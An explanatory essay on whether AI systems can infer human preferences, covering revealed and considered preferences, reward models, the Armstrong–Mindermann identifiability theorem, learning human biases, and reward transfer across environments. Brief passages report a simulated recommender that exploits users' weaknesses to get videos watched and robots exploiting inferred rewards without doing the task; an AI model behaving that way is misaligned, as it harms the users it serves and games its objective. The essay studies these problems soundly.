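# Whether AI systems can reliably predict human preferences across situations

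## What it means to predict a preference

Software that acts for people has to estimate what they want. A shopping service reorders groceries, a social media feed puts one post above another, and an AI agent sent to buy a plane ticket weighs the price against a long layover. Usually nobody has told the system what the person would want in that exact case, so it has to predict. Economists and psychologists have studied predictions of preferences for decades. In AI, the subject is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act according to the intentions or values of the people they serve.

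Here, a preference means a person's ranking of one option over another, such as an aisle seat over a window seat. AI researchers often use the word more loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, reports that they treat "values", "goals" and "preferences" as interchangeable. Defining a preference as a ranking still leaves a more serious ambiguity, because one person can hold several rankings of the same options at once.

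### Choices, statements and considered judgements

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because she finishes whatever is in front of her, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. The pantry keeps her supplied with milk, but she now eats far more chips than she wants to.

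A system could try to predict the choice a person makes, the judgement she states, or the judgement she would hold after informed reflection. If we extend the story a little, these three differ. At ten at night, with every size on the shelf, she opens the large bag. The next morning an app asks her what to reorder and she answers, a bit guiltily, that she wants no chips at all. If she thought it over with a month of receipts in front of her, she would settle on the small bags, because she likes Doritos and doesn't want to give them up. A prediction that matches one of these preferences would therefore be wrong about the other two.

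Economists call the ranking that best explains someone's choices a revealed preference, and the ranking the person reports a stated preference. The person's considered judgement has no settled name. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel writes of informed preferences, which are those a person would have if they were rational and informed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar idea, "deep preferences", which are those that would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments.

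The targets also differ in how a prediction can be checked. One can check a predicted choice by waiting to see what the person does, and a predicted statement by asking them, though people may shade their answers and the wording of the question can change them. Nobody can directly observe what the owner would think if she were better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests asking the person at a later date whether they still endorse how things went, which is easier to observe. The result depends on the date chosen, and a year of eating from the pantry may have changed the owner's tastes by then.

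Twitter's ranking algorithm showed the same split between behaviour and stated preference, at least for political tweets. The algorithm predicted what each user would reply to, retweet or linger over, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the platform longer. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the ten tweets it ranked first for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Both differences are small.

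The gap between what people say they want and what they engage with may be common among younger users. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Because they selected only people with this gap, the study cannot show how common it is, but they turned away only four volunteers for lacking it.

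Asking people what they want may not be enough. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from users' political opponents. The survey did not cover whether users would endorse that narrowing on reflection.

People are also not especially good at describing their own choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model when the experiment began, predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

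That experiment used both choices and instructions as evidence, and in both cases the target was the choice made. Evidence and target are easy to confuse. A system can use behaviour to predict what people will say, or use what they say to predict behaviour, and a good score on one target does not imply a good score on another. Ellis and Huang scored the model against whatever participants chose, including choices they might have changed after a second look.

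Kleinberg et al. point out that developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train their software on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, so software that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

### Reward functions and what researchers do with them

Most technical work on preferences translates them into numbers. A *reward function* represents what someone wants by giving each situation or action a number. For what the pantry's owner wants on reflection, it might give 2 to a week with a small bag, 1 to a week with a large bag and 0 to a week with none. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as "order a large bag whenever the shelf is empty". In reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function and an algorithm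 searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a record of behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert driver. The data are the car's positions and the driver's steering at each moment, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which that steering would be close to the best available. This requires an assumption about the driver, normally that she drives well apart from random slips.

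A *reward model* is trained to predict how people would rate or rank outputs. Engineers then use its predictions as the target when they train another model. For example, a person might compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. The reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the chatbot is trained to write answers that score well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

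*Regret* is how much worse a chosen policy does than the best available one, judged by the person's true preferences. If the pantry orders large bags for ten weeks, its owner gets 10 where small bags would have given her 20, so the regret is 10. A large prediction error doesn't always cause regret. A pantry that scored the small bag at 200 and the large one at 3 would predict her preferences very badly, but it would still order the small bag, so its regret would be zero.

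To get from comparisons to numbers, researchers need a formula that links the two. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two options. If the small bag has a reward of 2 and the large bag a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. So the owner should pick the small bag in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

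The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of a broader model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of human choice in the field. The broader model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility corresponds to reward and β measures how consistently a person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the better option. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

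Engineers mostly use the formula backwards, inferring rewards from observed comparisons, so the result depends on which comparisons they observe. Suppose the owner reaches for the large bag over the small one on three nights out of four. The formula then gives the large bag a reward ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the small bag's. If engineers fitted it to her considered judgements instead, the small bag would have the higher reward. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show which data reflect her lapses and which reflect what she wants.

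### Across which situations?

Preferences are easiest to predict in new cases of a familiar kind. For the second set of lotteries in their experiment, for example, Ellis and Huang multiplied the stakes by ten in two of the problems and slightly changed most of the others. Similarly, a pantry might use its experience of fifty ordinary weeks to decide what to stock for the fifty-first.

Prediction is harder under *distribution shift*, a change from the situations a model was trained on to those in which people use it. For example, the owner learns that she has diabetes, or a nephew with a nut allergy comes to stay. Gabriel observes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face. This leaves out rare situations such as emergencies, which may matter most morally.

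The system can also create situations that are new to the user. The owner had never lived with a shelf full of large bags until the pantry system filled one, so its records of her old habits were from different conditions. Milli and colleagues raise a similar concern about Twitter: users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, so over time the algorithm influences even the "chronological" feed that researchers use as a neutral baseline.

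This becomes the normal case as systems grow more capable. Leike and colleagues want AI to find solutions like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Inventive plans are a large part of the reason to build such a system, but they are also the plans with the least record of people choosing or rejecting anything similar.

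### What "reliable" could mean

An accuracy figure like 74% is an average, equivalent to nine or ten correct predictions in 13 lotteries, compared with six or seven for a coin flip. Averages are useful for comparing methods, but they can hide a complete misunderstanding of what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, but if it were used to choose things they would like, it would presumably offer them more boring tasks.

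For some uses the worst case matters more. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. One such purchase can outweigh many good ones. How much to worry depends on what the system can do. Leike and colleagues note that choosing music for someone offers fewer chances to cause damage than cleaning their room.

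A more modest standard allows a system to be wrong fairly often as long as its uncertainty is accurate. About 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should come true, and it can stop and ask when its confidence is low and the stakes are high. This seems to me the most useful of the three standards for an assistant that can consult a person, though it is of little help if the confidence figures are wrong in unfamiliar situations. Users cannot be counted on to recognize when a system's predictions are accurate. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants had to delegate their decisions to either an agent that had their past choices or one that had their instructions, and they picked the more accurate agent no more often than chance.

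Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that a system can learn a user's intentions to "sufficiently high accuracy". That assumption still needs to specify what the accuracy must be sufficient for.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two senses in which an AI might learn what people want. In *narrow value learning*, the system learns a person's aims in a particular task, such as to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct slips that the person would recognise as such, but it does not pursue a larger goal it has attributed to them.

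In *ambitious value learning* the system learns what the person wants over the very long run, well enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, describes the aim in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* as inferring from human behaviour a utility function that is "safe to maximize". A utility function here is a reward function over whole outcomes. To be safe to maximise, it must not lead to bad results even when a system far more capable than any person maximises it in situations nobody has seen. In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah adds that the goal is to exceed human performance, so copying what people do, including their mistakes, would not be enough.

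A narrow system can be reliable enough if its predictions are decent on average and it regularly asks people what they want. An ambitious system needs something close to a worst-case guarantee, because its optimisation will favour whatever the learned function overrates.

Christiano finds narrow value learning much more tractable but sees an obvious objection. A sufficiently clever machine will make better long-term plans than humans do, and people will want to use them, which goes well beyond correcting recognisable mistakes. He answers that narrow learning may be able to do more than it appears to. People have fairly clear preferences about staying in effective control of their AI systems and understanding their situation better, and a system that had learned those preferences could be very capable in pursuing them while continuing to ask its users questions. He expects effective narrow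 value learning to significantly simplify the problem of controlling AI, even superintelligent AI, though he concedes that researchers do not yet understand very well how narrow learning bears on that problem.

Companies already aim for something between following instructions literally and letting a model act freely on its own view of people's interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" and ask for care about people's "deep interests and intentions". Meeting that standard means predicting people's considered judgements, which is demanding. But they also rank human oversight above the model's other values, which limits how far the model should act on its own reading of anyone's interests.

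This leaves two questions, which may well have different answers. The first is whether an AI system can reliably predict people's preferences across situations, for whichever target and standard the task requires. The second is whether a planning system, which generates possible courses of action and selects among them, needs such predictions at all or could rely on people to compare the options it produces. Behaviour is the natural place to start on the first question, because there are enormous quantities of data on it. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of observation alone can separate what a person wants from how well the person goes about getting it.

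## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The pantry's owner may open a large bag of chips at night because she wants it, or because she gives in to a craving she would rather resist. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat what she wants and how she acts on it as two separate unknowns. The first is her reward function, R. The second is her *decision procedure*, p (which they call the "planner"). It turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy is therefore π = p(R).

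A system that watches a person can learn her policy π. To find out what she wants, it has to split π into a decision procedure p and a reward function R. By the theorem, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some decision procedure p for which p(R) = π, so her behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function.

Any reward function R is compatible with any observed behaviour π. Suppose a person's decision procedure produces π from every reward function. It then produces π from R, so R fits her behaviour. She would behave the same way whatever she wanted. This is an implausible description of real people, but no observation of their behaviour can rule it out.

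### Three bad explanations of one person

Suppose the owner only ever faces two situations, night and morning, and has two possible actions, eating chips or leaving them. She eats them at night and leaves them in the morning. That is her entire policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy perfectly. For hers, they look like this:

| Decision procedure | Eat at night | Leave at night | Eat in the morning | Leave in the morning |
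|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Three explanations fit a woman who eats chips at night. Under the indifferent procedure, she wants nothing and eats them out of fixed habit, so an AI system stocking her pantry would rate every shopping list equally good. Under the greedy procedure, she wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake and the system has nothing to improve. Under the anti-greedy procedure, she wants the reverse of everything she does and always picks the worse option, so the system would withhold chips at night and offer them at breakfast.

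A more sensible explanation is that she would rather leave the chips alone at both times, but gives in at night. Her behaviour fits this explanation, but it also fits the opposite one, that she would like chips at both times and goes against her own wishes every morning, perhaps out of guilt. Two observers could agree about everything she does and still disagree about whether she acts against her preferences in the morning or at night.

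### Why better prediction does not help

More data would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so it can predict her perfectly. All the explanations in the table make the same predictions in every situation, so no experiment on her behaviour could separate them.

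A wrong theory of which actions are mistakes can keep predicting those actions correctly forever, so observing more behaviour may never expose the error. This makes the problem different from ordinary scientific uncertainty. A wrong theory of the tides, for example, will eventually predict high water at the wrong time.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew about two milder kinds of ambiguity. The first is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling them all leaves the person's ranking of the options unchanged. The second is that several different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, but a system can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the person's rationality is not harmless, and observing the person in more environments does not resolve it.

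Asking a person about her preferences does not automatically solve the problem. Her answer is also behaviour, and embarrassment or self-deception may affect it. To treat the answer as evidence of what she wants, the system must assume something about how honest she is and how well she knows herself.

How much damage could a wrong guess do? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. If π is now the policy that the *system* follows, then

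max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

For any policy the system might choose, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the system only decides whether to stock chips, and rewards range from −1 to 1, so the worst possible regret is 2. If it stocks them, the owner may value having chips at −1 and not having them at 1, which makes the regret 2. If it doesn't stock them, her values may be the reverse, and the regret is again 2. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1 in both cases, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less. Copying the owner's own choices is no safer, because without some assumption about how she chooses, those choices might be the worst available.

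The bound describes a worst case but not its likelihood. Anyone who believes people are mostly competent will expect far less regret. But that belief is an assumption about how people make decisions, which the system could not have learned from behaviour alone.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle favours the degenerate explanations, even though these look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

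Any explanation that fits the policy can reproduce it by running the procedure on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate explanations come very close to this minimum. The indifferent explanation consists of the policy's program, an instruction to ignore the rewards, and rewards that are all set to zero. The greedy explanation adds to the policy's program a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy explanation is the greedy one with two more minus signs.

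Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the procedure that turns it into actions leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if a preference for simplicity led to the right explanation, it would barely favour that explanation over one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is to show that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they acknowledge that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what those people really wanted would have to include the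 size of each error. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard the arguments.

One weakness of this argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is written "0", making it shorter than all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The other weakness is that only intuition settles how much code counts as little.

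The other weak point is that a complex explanation could still be the shortest one available. Suppose the brain contains something like a set of goals and a set of faults. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then combine the two, and the degenerate explanations, which are built on top of that program, would be slightly longer. The complexity of human biases doesn't rule this out, since human behaviour is complex too. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, wrote that this part of the draft "needs more rigorous support", but found the authors' reply convincing enough to raise the score.

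The claim about simplicity is plausible, though nobody has fully proved it. The one-line theorem doesn't depend on the claim. Penalising programs for being slow as well as long doesn't help much either, because the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the policy.

### Why did Alice call?

The degenerate explanations describe people unlike anyone we have met, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example with two believable explanations. Alice and Bob are in the last round of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She can call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him take the pot.

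Perhaps Alice wants money. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and thinks he will be more receptive later in the evening if she lets him win. What she should do depends on what she believes about his cards:

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, so her call alone does not reveal which one she has.

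Watching Alice play other hands might not reveal what she wants, because if she is romantically interested in Bob, she might play hard all evening so that he enjoys beating a worthy opponent at the end. We could ask her, but people have strong reasons to be evasive about both romance and poker. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could probably tell in practice, for instance from a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but they argue that we would be relying on a great deal that we already assume about people.

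If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version of her estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. If the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, the code shows a difference between the two versions that their actions don't. Brains have no such labels, so someone studying a human Alice would first have to work out what each part of her brain represents.

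### How people manage it

People infer each other's wishes from behaviour every day, and are often right. Armstrong argues that they can do this because they have similar minds and bring the same background assumptions to the task. He and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody could derive them from observation alone.

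Most of the assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour are so familiar that we don't notice them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions are more contentious, such as that a person's moral values should outweigh their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand. A system could learn many of the assumptions from examples, but people would have to label at least some of them.

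The reply and the theorem are compatible. Behaviour is no evidence of what someone wants unless we make some assumptions, but with the right ones it can be very good evidence. The practical question is whether a machine can acquire the assumptions that people share, and whether those assumptions are good enough.

Language models seem to have learned at least some of the assumptions people use to infer preferences from behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that when models infer preferences from other people's choices, their inferences correlate highly with human ones. This is encouraging because nobody had to write the assumptions down. But the models also treated people as more rational than they are, a mistake people make about each other too. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language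 models imitate human biases even when a disclaimer identifies the behaviour as biased. Training on a great deal of text about human error evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish people's mistakes from their preferences.

Armstrong is mainly concerned with unfamiliar situations. Our intuitions about what other people want work well for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. He gives the example of programmers building a detector for clickbait (headlines that people click on but don't really want to read). They choose the training examples and decide when the results look right, so the detector depends on their own sense of what readers want. This is fine for ordinary headlines, because most people would agree with the programmers. But a powerful AI could change human life in strange ways, and people may have no shared intuitions about those changes for it to learn.

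### Doing better than the person

In 2015, Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out the practical difficulties of collecting and processing data, but he thought it was still wide open.

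He argues that predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a model, is not enough, because a perfect predictor also reproduces a person's mistakes, like the software trained on tired radiologists' diagnoses. A system meant to do better than the person has to distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. This requires a model of her mistakes, which greater predictive accuracy does not improve.

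Christiano accepts that the usual assumption, that people mostly pick the better option, works in narrow domains. It may be adequate for driving from one place to another, where the goal is clear and most mistakes are small slips, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and he sees no reason why describing all the ways they depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals should be easier than describing human behaviour in full.

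A system might not need a list of the mistakes people make. We could give people more information and more time to think, see how their judgements change, and have the system extrapolate from those changes. This is promising if the target is something like considered judgement, but it relies on the plausible but normative assumption that more information and time make judgements better.

A system that has a good model of someone's mistakes can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each simulated user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system that knew both, and aimed only to get its videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77% of the time and left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would like best got its videos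 watched to the end about 46% of the time and left users better off. The size of the gap depends on how they built the simulation, but the result illustrates why they would rather have AI systems learn people's values directly than learn their biases first and deduce their values from behaviour.

### Learning the mistakes from data

If people's biases are too hard to write down, a neural network might be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that doesn't account for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take might infer that she wanted to finish late.

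In the experiment, simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to overvalue immediate rewards, and each type also had a version that chose somewhat at random. A neural network had to learn how they made decisions, and the system then inferred the rewards from their behaviour.

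Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to make assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows for someone who consistently seeks out what she hates, so they added one of two other assumptions, either that the system was given the true rewards for some of the tasks or that the person planned almost optimally. To apply the second, they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust to the person's observed behaviour.

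They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this collected. The averages over all the simulated people were:

| What the system assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person usually picks the better option | 79.7% |
| Learned procedure, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
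| Learned procedure, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned procedure, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped the system infer preferences, but only with an extra assumption. The version without one recovered almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it predicted behaviour best. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, while the next best version predicted 64%. Choosing a system by its predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that recovered least about the person's preferences.

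The neural network could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation designed for perfect planners, the system recovered 98% of the reward from a perfect planner, but only 9% from someone who planned perfectly and acted with some randomness. An exact model of behaviour can therefore work very well when it is correct, but a mistake in it can cause disproportionately large errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that in some settings with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

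One possible way to get known rewards outside a simulation is to pay people in lottery tickets, a trick from experimental economics that Daniel Filan mentioned when he interviewed Shah about the work for his podcast. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But as Filan noted, this relies on expected utility, and real people don't always value probabilities that way. In the same interview, Shah said he was fairly confident that learning a reward function only from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He expected a useful assistant to draw on many other sources of information and to keep checking its plans with the user.

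Schwarzer and colleagues have since got much better results by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the decision procedure. The training examples paired behaviour with the true rewards. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, the network came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person. In a simulated robotics task, it inferred rewards from the movements of an arm that reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on those rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

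This largely solves the technical problem that held back the 2019 work. The theorem still applies, because the labelled rewards take the place of the normative assumptions. Researchers know the true rewards in a simulator because they wrote them, but nobody has such labels for what the pantry's owner would want on reflection. The method also requires people to behave the same way when the system is in use as they did during training. When the labelled examples missed some of the situations a robot later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

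Irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal a preference that rational behaviour would not. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from both, whichever she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better. An observer who knows that she is an optimist can therefore infer her preference from her mistake.

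People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who tries various genres before settling on thrillers. The answer again depends on what the observer assumes. If the viewer's estimates of each genre become accurate and he still chooses with some randomness, picking better genres more often, then how often he chooses each genre shows how much he likes it, up to a constant. If the observer assumes only that his average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which genre he likes best, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much he likes the others. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may behave the same way whether comedies are a close second or bore him, so a system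 that has only watched him choose thrillers cannot tell what to suggest when there are none left.

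## Why a preference learned in one setting may not carry to another

Even if a system knows exactly how a person's preferences turn into actions, the reward function it learns from her behaviour may fail when her circumstances change. This is a serious limitation, because much of the reason for learning a reward function is to use it in new settings. Engineers could train a robot to repeat what someone does in her own kitchen just by having it copy her. They infer what she wants so that the robot can also cook in a kitchen it has never seen.

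Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a reward function learned in one environment is safe to use in another. They considered changes in the *dynamics*, the probabilities of what happens after each action, and in the *discount factor*, γ, which sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9 now.

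### One door, two rooms

A person stands in a corridor with a single door. Half the time it leads to room 1 and half the time to room 2, and she has no influence over which. Waiting in the corridor is dull, so it has a reward of −0.5. Here are two things she might want:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Value of the door now | Value if it always leads to room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes room 1 and dislikes room 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
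| She doesn't care about either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The door is worth 0 in both cases, which is better than waiting, so a rational person goes through it whichever row describes her. If she chooses with some randomness, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she goes through about 62% of the time in both cases, because the formula depends only on the expected reward. A system could therefore watch her make this choice for years without learning whether she cares which room she gets.

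Then a builder changes the door so that it always leads to room 2. If she dislikes that room, she should now stay in the corridor, since −0.5 is better than −1. If she doesn't care, she should still go through. A system that had chosen the second row would send her through the door, and its regret would be 0.5 if the first row were true.

A customer might buy a bakery's surprise bag every Friday, with an even chance of getting sweet or savoury food. Her purchases are evidence of how much she values that mixture, but not of how much she would value a bag that was always sweet.

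### Small changes, large errors

Even a small change in the odds can do a lot of harm. Suppose the two rooms are worth +1,000 and −1,000. The door is still worth 0 when the odds are even, so her behaviour is the same as before. If the chance of room 2 rises from 50% to 51%, the door is worth −20. Large rewards that cancel out in one environment can't be detected from behaviour there, but they stop cancelling out when the odds change.

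Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this, using a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The measure removes the parts of each function that cannot affect how it ranks policies, scales what remains to the same size, and compares the results. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1, the maximum, if they are opposites. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong function could produce a policy that does poorly under the right one.

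Any true reward function belongs to a set of reward functions that would all produce the same behaviour in the original environment. If the dynamics differ in the new environment, even in a single state, this set contains functions that are a distance of 1 apart there. A system that picks one function from the set may therefore pick the opposite of the true one. No rule for picking avoids this problem, because some other candidate is always at least 0.5 away from the chosen function. The result covers the three behavioural models that researchers use most often, and any other model in which behaviour depends on an action's expected reward but not on how that reward is spread over the possible outcomes.

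Skalse and Abate use a robot on a slippery grid to show how a preference learned in one setting can fail to carry to another. When the robot tries to go right, it moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the same behaviour is best under both functions everywhere on the slippery floor. Once the floor is dry and the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, going right is best under the first function, but going left is best under the second.

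Changing the discount factor, γ, causes the same problem, because rewards can cancel out over time as well as across outcomes. For example, a traveller can go home directly or stop somewhere on the way. We add 0.9 × X to the reward for the first leg of the longer route and subtract X from the reward for the second. If γ is 0.9, discounting shrinks the second change to 0.9 × X, so the two changes cancel and her choices stay the same. If γ is 0.89, the value of the longer route changes by 0.01 × X, which is a gain of 10 if X is 1,000 and a loss of 10 if X is −1,000. So two reward functions can both fit her behaviour at 0.9 even though, at 0.89, one would make her always stop and the other would make her never stop.

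One reason to give an assistant a different discount factor from its user's is that people want help with long-term planning. An assistant that gives more weight to future rewards than its user does will combine the rewards it learned from her behaviour with a discount factor that did not produce that behaviour.

### Which mistakes about people do harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has a correct behavioural model. Skalse and Abate also worked out how wrong each of the three standard models can be before the system infers the wrong rewards. The *optimal* model assumes that a person always takes the best action. The *Boltzmann-rational* model is the general form of the Bradley–Terry formula, with β representing the person's consistency. The *maximum-entropy* model assumes that the person seeks reward while also keeping their behaviour as random as possible, with a weight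 α setting how much the randomness counts. The person may therefore favour a slightly worse action because it leaves more options open.

How much error is acceptable depends on whether the system only has to find the best policy or has to rank all policies correctly. It may need the full ranking if, for instance, the best policy could turn out to be unavailable.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when finding the best policy | Errors tolerated when ranking all policies |
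|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the best action is always the likeliest and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α |

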